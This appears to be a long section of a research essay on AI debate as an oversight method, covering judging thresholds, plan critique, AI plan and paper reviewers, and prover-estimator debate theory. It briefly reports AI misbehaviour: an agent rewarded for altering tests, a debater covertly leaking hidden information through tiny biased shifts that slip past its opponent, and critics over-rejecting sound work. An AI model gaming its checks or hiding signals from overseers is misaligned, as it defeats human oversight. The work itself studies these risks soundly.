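Where the burden should lie depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the chance, after the debate, that the plan is bad. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a bad plan and *R* the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting the plan has an expected cost of *pA*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. The judge should therefore accept if

*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

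If accepting a bad plan is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the judge should accept any plan that is more likely good than bad. If it is nine times as harmful, the judge should accept a plan only when *p*, the probability that the plan is bad, is below 10%.

With a long plan, the relative harm of the two errors can decide the verdict before the debate begins. In the model, *p* is 51% after an objection to a fifty-step plan and 47% after a check of five steps finds no flaw. A judge with a threshold of 10% rejects the plan in both cases, and a judge with a threshold of 90% accepts it in both. The evidence can change the verdict only if the two errors are almost equally harmful.

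### What each error costs

There is a case for being strict in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds the worry that a coding agent rewarded for altering the tests its program has to pass may come to act as if the ends justify the means in other situations too. The DeepMind team therefore sees some merit in a critic that has an advantage. It calls this arrangement "conservative" because it demands so much of the proposer, but admits that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence.

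The training experiments only partly support this view. In one experiment, the proposals kept improving even as false rejections rose. But accuracy collapsed when DeepMind's critics, who could write at length, won almost every debate. False rejections seem tolerable as long as the judge still favours correct proposals over wrong ones.

A false rejection withholds a reward, and it can also train the proposer to avoid a good method. Suppose training compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of eight, where accepted attempts get 1 and rejected ones get 0. If all eight are correct but the judge rejects two because they use an unusual method, the average is 0.75. The six accepted attempts are then 0.25 above average and the two rejected ones 0.75 below, so training makes the unusual method rarer. These effects mostly cancel out if the judge's errors are random, but if critics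 have an effective line of attack against one kind of plan, the proposer learns to avoid that kind, even when the plans are good.

Strictness also protects the judge less than it appears to. A judge who rejects every fifty-step plan that draws an objection accepts only 4% of the bad plans, but also only 8% of the good ones. If half of the submitted plans are bad, 34% of the accepted ones are bad, and the judge reviews an average of 17 plans to accept one. If the critic objected to good and bad plans equally often, the accepted plans would be no better than the rejected ones.

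When an overseer is deciding whether to carry out a plan, the harm from a false rejection depends on the alternative. If the city in the earlier example can keep its emergency call centre where it is for another year, rejecting a good relocation plan does little harm beyond the delay. If the present building is about to close, a false rejection could be as dangerous as a botched move. *R* is then large, and the judge should accept a plan even if it has a considerable chance of failing.

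### How proposers might adapt

A strict judge gives proposers a reason to be vague. In the model, a good fifty-step plan escapes objection 8% of the time. If the proposer could present the same plan as five broad steps, each no more likely to draw an objection than before, it would escape 77% of the time. A bad plan's chance would rise by about the same factor, from 4% to 41%. A proposer could instead defend every step at length. That might answer complaints about missing justifications, but it would give the judge more to read and the critic more claims to attack.

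There is little evidence so far that trained proposers do either. Although the critics in DeepMind's experiments learned to complain about skipped steps, the proposer was still taking shortcuts late in training. It also occasionally declared a problem flawed, even though it had been told that every question could be solved. A planner could similarly claim that the goal is unreachable. But the proposer had little room to be vague in these experiments, because it received a negative reward if it didn't mark a definite final answer, which few plans have.

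Making proposals easier to check may also make them worse. The DeepMind team suspects that its proposer did worse when it had to write short numbered steps because keeping to the format left it less capacity for the mathematics.

The dishonest debaters in the physics experiments used vagueness to win debates, but their task was to defend wrong answers, so they are weak evidence about a planner with a good plan. Barnes and Christiano describe a related trick, in which every claim is correct but the claims together suggest something false, so the critic has no false claim to attack. Their remedy was to have each argument include the question of which answer its claims favour when taken together. A critic of a vague plan could similarly ask whether the listed steps would achieve the goal if all of them succeeded.

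### When the judge can hear only a few points

A judge with little time can get more out of a debate by deciding in advance which replies will count. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out the best rules for a small case. Five facts bear on a decision, and each is equally likely to favour either side. The side with at least three facts in its favour should win. Both debaters know all five facts, while the judge knows none and has time to hear only two. Debaters cannot lie, and they can present only facts that favour their own side. The best rule produces the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

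Suppose only the proposer speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable facts. The judge then errs in 10 of the 32 cases. If the judge instead sorts the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requires two favourable facts from the same group, the errors fall to four. A proposer with three favourable facts can always meet this requirement, while one with only two often cannot. If both sides present one fact at the same time, the judge makes at least five errors. The best arrangement is for the proposer to present one fact and the critic to reply with another, which leaves three errors if only certain replies win for the critic.

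| Proposer's fact | Replies that win for the critic | Replies that lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Fact 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Fact 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Fact 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Fact 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the proposer presents fact 1 and the critic replies with fact 3. The two facts carry equal weight, but the critic would have won with fact 2, so the judge can infer that fact 2 favours the proposer. With two facts for the proposer, one for the critic and two unknown, the proposer's side is right with probability 75%. If the critic replies with fact 2, the probability is only 20%, partly because a proposer with a stronger opening would have used it. The judge therefore has no reason to depart from the rule after hearing the debate. This matters because, as Glazer and Rubinstein explain in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, the rule that is best before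 a debate could otherwise require a verdict that the judge no longer believes.

The judge has learned about a fact that neither side presented. The critic's omission is informative because the judge decided beforehand what the critic should say if it can. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a similar idea in a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty, where a single speaker can present only one piece of evidence. The listener ranks the possible pieces in advance and takes the speaker's choice to mean that all the higher-ranked pieces are unfavourable. An overseer could likewise give a planner a ranked list of concerns and ask for evidence on the highest one that the planner can answer.

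People seem to draw such inferences without being taught. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine defending the claim that education had improved in most capital cities. An opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student can reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the city nearest Bangkok, and no more than 21% chose any other city. Distance has no bearing on the claim, but a reply about Brussels suggests that the facts about Manila were unhelpful. In another experiment, a friend praises the musician at the far left of a band. About 66% of the students thought it more persuasive to reply that the next musician was terrible than to criticise the fourth from the left.

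A loose version of this rule can be worse than hearing only one side. If the critic must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the region, the judge makes seven errors. The judge makes only four by hearing just the proposer and requiring two cities from the same group. An overseer would therefore have to specify exactly which replies count, and the best list may look arbitrary.

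Glazer and Rubinstein give every error the same weight, but their rules produce different mixes of false acceptances and false rejections. When the proposer speaks first, there are two false acceptances and one false rejection. When the critic speaks first, there are one false acceptance and two false rejections. If only the critic speaks and must present two facts from the same group, all four errors are false rejections. Hearing only the critic is therefore the best of these options if a false acceptance is more than twice as bad as a false rejection, even though it produces more errors in total.

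These rules suit decisions that depend on weighing many considerations, such as whether a plan is better than the alternatives. The judge doesn't need them for a plan that fails if any step fails, as long as the critic can prove which step is bad, because that proof shows that the plan fails. Unlike critics in the model, real critics bluff and sometimes cannot find the flaw.

Another of Glazer and Rubinstein's rules shows how much the judge's accuracy depends on the critic recognising false claims and being unable to fake a proof. The proposer claims, without proof, that three facts are favourable, and the critic wins by proving that one of them is not. The judge hears only one proof but never errs, because a proposer with fewer than three favourable facts must make a false claim, and the critic always recognises false claims. If the critic recognised each false claim only half the time,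 the judge would err in about six of the 32 cases on average, always by accepting proposals it should have rejected. If the critic could also fake a proof, the judge would reject good proposals as well.

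## How judging a plan differs from judging an answer

One wrong step invalidates a proof until someone repairs it, but a plan can contain several mistakes and still succeed. A mistake may be too small to matter, the people carrying out the plan may correct it, or they may have a fallback. A judge who knows that an objection to a plan is true therefore still has to decide whether it is decisive, meaning that the plan would be worse than the alternative even after the best available repair.

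Let *t* be the probability that an objection is true, and *f* the probability that a true objection makes the plan fail despite repairs and fallbacks. The risk from the objection is *tf*. If the objection is to a necessary step in a proof, *f* is 1, so the judge only has to estimate *t*. For a plan, *f* can be anything from 0 to 1. An objection that is certainly true but has a 1% chance of ruining the plan matters much less than one that has a 20% chance of being true but would certainly ruin it.

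### Three objections to one plan

Suppose the city in the earlier example must leave its emergency call centre in four months, when the lease ends. The proposer's plan has twelve steps:

1. Survey the new building.
2. Order its phone lines.
3. Install 40 desks.
4. Copy the address database.
5. Train the staff.
6. Test the lines.
7. Ask a neighbouring centre to stand by.
8. Send half the night shift to the new building.
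9. At midnight, switch all calls to backup lines for six hours.
10. Move the radio equipment.
11. Switch the calls to the new building.
12. Close the old one.

The critic objects that the plan provides only 40 desks for the centre's 52 employees. This is true but harmless, because no more than 30 of them work at the same time. The proposer points this out in reply, and the judge can confirm it from the rota.

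The critic also objects that moving the radio equipment takes eight hours, while the backup lines are available for only six. The plan would leave the city unable to answer calls for two hours. The proposer concedes this and books the lines for eight hours. The critic replies that the move would then last until eight in the morning, when there are more calls than the backup lines can carry. The proposer moves the start to ten in the evening, which solves both problems. The flaw was serious but fixable, and the critic had to check the fix as well.

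Finally, the critic objects that the new building cannot receive the locations of mobile callers until the phone company upgrades its exchange in ten months. The proposer answers that the neighbouring centre can take the mobile calls until then. The critic replies that this centre can handle only 50 extra calls an hour, while the city receives up to 300 from mobile phones. If the proposer has no other fallback, the plan fails.

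The three objections look alike because each names a step and a fact that the judge can check. Only the replies show which one is fatal. In Elasky's experiments with programs and puzzles, when debate helped, rebuttals changed few verdicts. Rebuttals may matter more for plans, because the critic can show that a flaw is real without knowing what the proposer could do about it.

An overseer also has to decide whether proposers may amend their plans during a debate. If they may not, the judge has to reject a good plan over a small flaw, such as a phone contract that is two hours too short. If they may amend without limit, a proposer can submit careless work and leave the critic to find the mistakes, and each new version is another chance for the critic to miss a flaw. Reducing the proposer's reward with each amendment might discourage careless plans while still allowing repairs.

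Fallbacks need the same scrutiny as the main plan. Suppose the final switch to the new building has a 10% chance of failing, and returning to the old building would work in 80% of those cases. The risk that both fail is then 2%. But if both buildings depend on the same cable, a break in it would stop both the switch and the fallback, and the risk could be close to 10% again. A fallback that does work makes the plan depend less on any one step, as prover-estimator debate requires.

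*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI models carry out research on their own. The researchers began with a single hypothesis per project, and even minor errors in running an experiment made the system revise the whole idea. They then had it prepare several related hypotheses, so that it could adjust one when an experiment failed and keep the rest.

### How true objections can mislead

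A critic can mislead the judge without saying anything false, so checking whether its objections are true does not protect the judge. For example, a critic of a plan to move a call centre could point out that the new building lost power twice last year, but leave out that the old one lost power five times. It could also say that the move "puts every caller at risk for eight hours", when the only change for callers is a slightly longer wait.

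*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a mathematical account of a related problem. In its example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe does so correctly, but picks evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to assess.

In the model, a debater has a task objective Φ, such as its chance of winning, and a hidden objective Ψ. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it gives to the hidden objective, while keeping Φ above some acceptable level. Ψ measures how much the debate reveals to the judge about a binary fact *Q* that is not part of the question.

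The model has been applied to an existing form of debate with cross-examination, in which a long computation with random steps represents the argument. At each step, the debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The opponent can stop the debate if a report seems too inaccurate, and the judge then checks only that step. A debater with a hidden objective raises every report by a small amount Δ if *Q* has one value and lowers it by Δ if *Q* has the other.

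If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), an honest opponent has almost no grounds to stop the debate, and the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. Here *d* is at least 150, and it is larger when errors in the steps affect the result more. But the information about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. Many shifts that are each too small to punish can therefore add up to a clear signal.

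The shifts in this proof are tiny. With *d* = 150, Δ must be below 1/2400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Holland and colleagues propose a remedy that lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* reports. With a large enough window, a debater that keeps shifting its reports in one direction wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60%. To catch shifts of about 1/(16*d*), the window must cover at least 256 reports, and the judge must check all of them. The remedy does not stop a debater from passing on information in other ways.

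In this purely theoretical work, the verdict stays correct and only the side information is a problem. With a plan, side information can change the verdict, because the judge has to weigh the plan against an alternative. For example, a judge who has heard only about the new building's power cuts may reject the move because of them.

An earlier experiment shows how much harm selecting true facts can do. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) used the hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each point in the treatment, doctors had chosen one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two AI debaters argued for different combinations by revealing measurements from the patient's record, six out of 44 in total. The judge, a small neural network trained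 to prefer the doctor's choice, saw only those six.

When the six measurements were random, the judge preferred the doctor's choice to a random alternative in 65% of cases. When a trained debater picked all six to support the doctor's choice, that share rose to nearly 90%. In another test, an adversary picked three of the six to support the alternative. If the other three came from a debater that had trained without an opponent, the judge's accuracy fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing, even though every measurement was real. If they came from a debater that had trained against an opponent, accuracy was about 85%.

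Sukovic and Radanovic also used the verdicts as part of the reward for an AI that recommends treatments. The judge came to favour its recommendations, with little loss in estimated patient outcomes. But they assumed that the doctor was always right, and each debate concerned one pair of doses at one moment rather than a course of treatment. Because the judge chose between two treatments, there are no separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

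### How well AI models check plans

Separate error rates are available for planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time and a program can check the plan exactly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 Blocksworld plans and 500 plans for Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with its terms disguised. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench, a standard planning test. They reported precision and recall, from which the two error rates can be calculated.

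| Study | Model | Plans | Bad plans accepted | Good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues | GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Stechly and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Ramani and colleagues | GPT-4o | PlanBench | 2.9% | 32.0% |
| Ramani and colleagues | GPT-5 | PlanBench | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In Mystery Blocksworld, where the vocabulary was unfamiliar, GPT-4 rejected almost every plan, whereas the weak judges of mathematics and code described earlier mostly accepted too much. This made GPT-4 useless as its own critic, and its success rate fell from 4% to zero when it could revise its plans until it approved one. In ordinary Blocksworld, the same process raised the rate from 40% to 55%, and it reached 87% when an exact checker pointed out the first error in each plan.

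By 2025, GPT-5 had nearly eliminated both errors on simple plans. Ramani and colleagues also had it translate each plan into a formal model for an exact checker, which is reliable only if the translation is accurate. This made the results worse. The method produced no verdict on 7% of the plans. Of the remaining plans, it wrongly rejected about 7% of the valid ones.

The critic's instructions also matter. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports tests in which models from 2024 criticised and revised their own plans up to ten times. With detailed instructions to check the conditions for each action and then write down the resulting state, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on a harder set of Blocksworld puzzles rose from 56% to 80%. With only a general request to evaluate the plan carefully, it rose to 58%.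 The critic rarely rejected a good plan. Most of its remaining errors were accepting bad plans, and these accumulated over the rounds because the model stopped as soon as it approved a plan.

A solution to one of these puzzles has the form of a plan, but the judge checks it like a proof. One impossible move makes the whole plan wrong, and nobody can repair it along the way. The results therefore show whether a model can recognize a true objection, but not whether it can judge if that objection matters.

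A correct plan for a robot can still fail if the robot drops something. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a critic that uses a learned simulation to predict the result of each plan. The planning model alone proposed a correct plan in 93% of trials, and adding the critic raised this to 100%. With a weaker simulation, the critic could not verify 38% of the plans within the available attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans the critic approved.

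A plan's outcome is an unreliable guide to whether the judge was right. A good plan that fails through bad luck looks like a false acceptance. A rejected plan usually has no outcome, so an overseer who learns from experience will see many of the false acceptances and almost none of the false rejections. That could make the overseer stricter over time, whether or not strictness is justified.

The same choice between loose and strict checks arises when several AIs carry out a plan together. According to *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), generic checks of each step rarely rejected correct work but often accepted incorrect work. Checks that the planner wrote for each task generally accepted less incorrect work, but on some programming tasks they rejected more correct work.

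### Research proposals and reviews

Research proposals are closer to the plans that overseers would want to debate. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) turned experiments from published machine learning papers into 1,858 proposals and made a copy of each with a planted flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder version in each pair, and was tested on both orders. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The paper excluded pairs that other models found easy, and human reviewers estimated that 86% of the remaining pairs were valid.

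In some of the mistakes, the models got the facts right but misjudged how much they mattered. One model noticed that a proposal excluded certain failures from its results. It called this a red flag when it read the sound proposal first, but praised it as the right solution when it read the flawed one first. Another model preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal openly disclosed the leak. In general, the models favoured flawed proposals that looked specific or followed common practice. A planner could exploit this by adding detail. The test does not give separate rates for accepting flawed proposals and rejecting sound ones, since the model had to choose one proposal from each pair.

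Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted 42 kinds of weakness in six real applications for British research funding, such as unrealistic timelines, missing staff and inflated budgets. AI reviewers based on gpt-oss-20b, a small model that could run without sending confidential text elsewhere, detected 21.2% of the planted weaknesses. Reviewing each part of an application separately worked best, at 29%, but led to lower scores. A panel of five AI personas did no better than a single review.

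The reviewers would not necessarily have approved 79% of bad proposals, since some of the planted weaknesses, such as unexplained acronyms, would hardly justify rejection. The study also reports no rate of false rejections. Experienced human reviewers found most of the AI comments valid, but the comments focused on details, such as data protection rules, that the humans considered too minor for a funding decision. The models also tended to fill gaps from context instead of pointing them out, which is risky if the plan depends on the missing information.

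Models sometimes miss obviously fatal flaws. In the four research attempts, they recommended an approach that could not run within the limit of six hours on one GPU. They also approved an experiment with basic errors in its logic.

AI reviewers of finished papers often err in the other direction. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of 24 accepted and 24 rejected AI safety papers. Most of the AI systems labelled 25% to 55% of their concerns about the accepted papers as decisive, while Jin counted none of the human reviewers' concerns about those papers as decisive. One system, which runs on Claude Opus and gives its own verdict, rejected about 92% of the accepted papers. It also raised 44% of the concerns that human reviewers had about the rejected papers, so it often found real problems but gave them too much weight.

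Jin treats the conference's decision as correct, although some accepted papers may have fatal flaws. But scientists who assessed AI reviews directly noticed the same tendency. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one of them described a complaint about unused code as "about as minor as a criticism can be". *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) concludes that the difficulty is shifting from producing criticism to deciding which criticism holds up once someone checks the evidence.

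Judges can make that decision more consistently by asking separately whether a flaw exists and how much it matters. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, first checks whether a flaw exists in the paper and only then whether it is critical or minor. A flaw is critical if fixing it would require new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) lists the fatal flaws in advance. A section of a proposal scores zero if it invents a dataset, uses a fundamentally unsuitable measure or ignores the task's constraints, and otherwise receives a graded score. A judge with such a list cannot treat a minor flaw as fatal, but may let through a fatal flaw that is missing from the list.

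### What carries over from mathematics and code

A critic rewarded only for rejections should learn to attack sound plans just as it learned to attack sound solutions, because the reward causes the behavior in both cases. The problem may well be worse with plans. In mathematics, the critics often had to bluff, and a judge who checked their claims could catch them. But almost every long plan has some minor flaw, so a critic can mislead the judge without saying anything false. Checking objections, which helped with programs and puzzles, therefore protects good plans less well unless the judge also asks how each flaw would affect the plan.

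Two other problems should carry over: critics adopt the proposer's framing, and testing many plans with the same check selects for plans whose flaws the check misses.

We can be less sure that untrained judges will be too lenient. The models in the four research attempts accepted impossible plans, while Jin's reviewers rejected good papers, and neither study measured both kinds of error on plans of realistic length. The benefits of debate training may also not carry over to plans. They depended on correct solutions winning more often than wrong ones, but the plans that win could be those with the fewest visible flaws, such as cautious plans that achieve little. Strict word limits also leave a critic little room to show that no repair or fallback would work.

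A hidden flaw may be less dangerous in a plan than in a proof if a fallback covers it. The overseer can also gather evidence independently of the debaters, for instance by sending a hundred test calls to the new building before moving any staff. Such testing does not help with steps that the city can neither rehearse nor undo, where a mistaken verdict does the most harm.

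## Asking the critic for probabilities instead of the flaw

In the debates described so far, a critic that knows a plan is bad but cannot find the bad step has nothing useful to tell the judge. Two rule changes can help. One has the proposer write out its entire argument for the critic to read, and the other lets the critic say how likely each part of the argument is to be true without saying which part is wrong.

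### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops the theory of the debate mentioned earlier, in which the proposer writes out every step and the judge checks only the step the critic disputes. One of its examples is a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Nobody could read the whole contract each time an AI drafts one in training, but a person could read the sentence the critic disputes.

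An honest critic can win this debate even against a proposer with unlimited computing power. The drawback is the length of the written argument. If a case rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, the proposer has to write out a million claims. For a large change to a program, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

Many steps also have no clear right answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the proposer state a probability for them. Suppose the proposer plans and carries out a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and says there is a 75% chance that a human would agree. If the critic disputes that probability, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them see a flaw.

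With probabilities, small errors at many steps can add up to a large error in the result. Let *K* be the largest factor by which errors in individual judgements can grow. The number of human judgements the judge needs is proportional to *K*². For a 100-step plan that fails if any step fails, *K* is about 100, so the judge needs about 10,000 times as many judgements as when *K* is 1. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the proof imply roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though such constants are usually much larger than practice requires. The judge needs only one check if every step is plainly right or wrong.

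After training, the debate continues without human judges, and people trust the proposer's output unless the critic points out a flaw. That rule favours acceptance, so its safety is limited by how well the critic can find flaws in the written argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require the proposer to write everything out. The debaters follow a single path through the argument, and the critic only estimates probabilities. It works as follows:

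1. The proposer gives its answer, for instance that a plan will work. The critic gives the probability that this is true.
2. The proposer says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then lists a few subclaims and the rule connecting them to the main claim, for instance that the plan works if all of them are true.
3. The critic gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. From these follow a probability for each subclaim and a new one for the main claim.
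4. The proposer picks the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the main claim.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim directly.

The proposer gains points if it correctly says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and loses points if it gets this wrong. The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. In the last round, the human's answer shows how far off the critic was. In earlier rounds, the score depends on the gap between the critic's old probability for the current claim and the new one implied by its estimates for the subclaims.

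Suppose the proposer claims that a city's backup phone lines can carry all its emergency calls, and the critic puts the probability at 20%. The proposer says this is too low and lists subclaims about the lines' capacity and power supply. If the critic's estimates for these imply 90%, the proposer scores for the 70-point gap. To stay at 20%, the critic has to doubt at least one subclaim, and the proposer can pursue that doubt until a human settles it.

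Now suppose the argument is obfuscated. It has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The critic gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and the main claim 0%, which is consistent because it is certain that one of the ten is false. The proposer picks a subclaim, which is true nine times out of ten. If the proposer says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in those nine cases and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it gains nothing.

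The proposer could split the chosen subclaim into ten more and hide the possible flaw again. The critic would then give each new subclaim 99%, and the proposer could usually gain only 0.01. With *q* subclaims in each round, the second split shrinks the usual gain from 1/*q* to 1/*q*², and the occasional large loss still cancels it out. If the critic had to name the false subclaim, it would find the flaw after two rounds in only one debate in a hundred. In the factoring example, the critic could likewise be sure that a number has factors and spread its doubt over all the ranges where they might lie.

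### What the theorem guarantees

An honest proposer also has to be able to win, even if the critic denies a true claim. This depends on how quickly small doubts about the subclaims add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any error ε, whenever the critic's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

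The scoring uses the same number, ρ, to weight each round ρ times as much as the one before. Suppose ρ is 2 and the critic's estimate for the main claim is off by 60 percentage points. If its estimates for the subclaims are inconsistent with that estimate, it is penalized immediately. If they are consistent, at least one of them must be off by 30 points or more. Errors count double in the next round, so the penalty there is at least as large. The critic therefore can't reduce its penalty by spreading a lie over the subclaims.

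For a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the proposer can answer every subclaim correctly and its arguments are ρ-stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the critic does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy the proposer uses, some critic can hold its average payoff to at most *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *c* is the share of questions that the proposer answers correctly, and η is a small margin that the critic can reduce with more computation.

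A proposer that often gives wrong answers thus earns less than an honest one, provided that η is small compared with 1/ρ^(*d*+1). The critic needs an amount of computation proportional to

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question, and it may consult the proposer's strategy at every step of the computation. The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because the critic has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. With two subclaims it is 64, but with ten it is already about a billion, so the proposer can list only a few at a time.

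The proof starts with a critic that assigns equal probability to every combination, then corrects each systematic error the proposer could detect. After a limited number of corrections, the proposer can no longer distinguish the critic's estimates from the truth. Any method the proposer had for locating the flaw would by then be built into the critic. But nobody could make these corrections, because each requires the right answers. The proof shows that a good critic of limited size exists, but leaves open whether training would find it.

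Training would have to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic finds its best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times for each update of the proposer. At this equilibrium, the proposer answers nearly all questions correctly, as long as it can give stable arguments for nearly all of them. This guarantee concerns averages over many questions, and the score in a single debate is an imperfect indicator of whether the proposer is right. The protocol is therefore better suited to training than to deciding whether to carry out a particular plan.

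The description above follows the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem. In the 2025 version, the debate continued with the probability of the chosen subclaim given how the earlier subclaims had turned out, whereas the corrected version uses its overall probability. The definition of stability also changed. It used to require ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank from the subclaims to the main claim. It now allows larger values, but the guaranteed payoff falls as ρ grows.

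### Sound plans that need every step

Suppose an honest proposer has a sound plan with 100 steps, all of them necessary. A critic that gives each step a 99% probability of being right seems to agree with nearly everything. Yet if the steps are independent, the whole plan has only a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of working. The critic can also claim that exactly one step is bad, which can leave each step at 99% but puts the plan at 0%. In both cases, the proposer can point only to errors of one percentage point in the steps. Because such errors can produce an error of 100 points about the plan, ρ is 100.

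The critic would give the same estimates for a bad plan with one hidden flaw, and only the scores would differ. The proposer gains 0.01 each time a human checks a step of the sound plan, but nothing on average with the bad one.

An overseer can make the scoring suit such plans by choosing a high ρ, but this weakens the reward for honesty. Suppose a sound plan has ten necessary steps and the debate has one level of subclaims. If ρ is 2, a critic that accepts the plan gives the proposer 1/2², or 0.25 points. A critic that claims one step is bad gives each step a 90% chance of being good, and loses only 0.1 points when a human confirms the step that the proposer picks. The critic therefore does better by denying that the plan works. If ρ is 10, the critic loses 0.01 points by accepting the plan and still loses 0.1 by denying it, so it does better by accepting, but the honest proposer can then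 count on only 0.01 points.

The proposer can improve its guaranteed payoff by dividing a long plan in stages. For example, it can split a chain of 128 steps in half, then split one of the halves, and so on, reaching a single step after seven splits. Each split has two subclaims and a ρ of 2. The guaranteed payoff is 1/2^8, or 1/256, compared with 1/128², or about 1/16,000, if the proposer lists all 128 steps at once. When the proposer splits the chain this way, doubling its length halves the guaranteed payoff.

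For such a chain, the protocol is hardly better than guessing. A critic that picked a half at random each time would reach a single bad step in one debate out of 128. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates before training gets a useful signal, which is also 128 here. The protocol has an advantage only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

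The upper bound on the critic's computation is also about 4 trillion times the length of the question, multiplied by an unspecified constant, if the proposer is to be wrong on fewer than 5% of questions about 128-step chains. This bound comes from a proof, and real training might need far less. Still, a judge who could check every step would do better to check all 128. The theory is meant for arguments too large to check in full.

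A plan is more stable if it can survive some failures. If the 100-step plan still works when any one step fails, a critic who says the plan fails must claim at least two steps are bad. The critic's probabilities must then be wrong by an average of two percentage points per step instead of one, so ρ falls from 100 to 50.

Long chains cause similar trouble when there is no critic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, and design protocols in which a judge questions a single AI. One kind relies on spot checks, and requires that the result stay the same if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if more than 5% of the judgements behind it are wrong. If the conclusion is false, sixty random checks will find a wrong judgement with a probability of about 95%. But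 if the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the judge would have to check them all. Debate with a fully written argument avoids this because the critic can point to the wrong step, provided it can find it.

### Safe, but not always useful

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. The soundness part of the theorem does not assume stability, so a dishonest proposer cannot benefit from an unstable argument. Only the guarantee for honest proposers requires stability. UK AISI describes the result as "safe for all queries but useful only for stable queries", because the protocol does not answer unstable ones.

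The protocol thus reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. This is safe only if leaving a question unanswered does no harm, which is not true for a city whose emergency call centre is about to close. If the city's only workable plans need every step to succeed, the protocol cannot reliably reward the AI for proposing one.

A proposer could try to make its argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that if a critic believes each subclaim with 90% probability, it should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. They used a voting method from John von Neumann to show that this is possible when every basic claim has enough independent evidence. But the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. For example, three engineers may all vouch for the phone lines because they read the same faulty manual. If overseers rely on such evidence,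 safety also depends on its independence.

The method also seems to help less under the corrected definition of stability, which allows a critic to claim that several pieces of evidence fail together even if they are independent. More evidence for each step then does not lower ρ for a plan that needs all of its steps.

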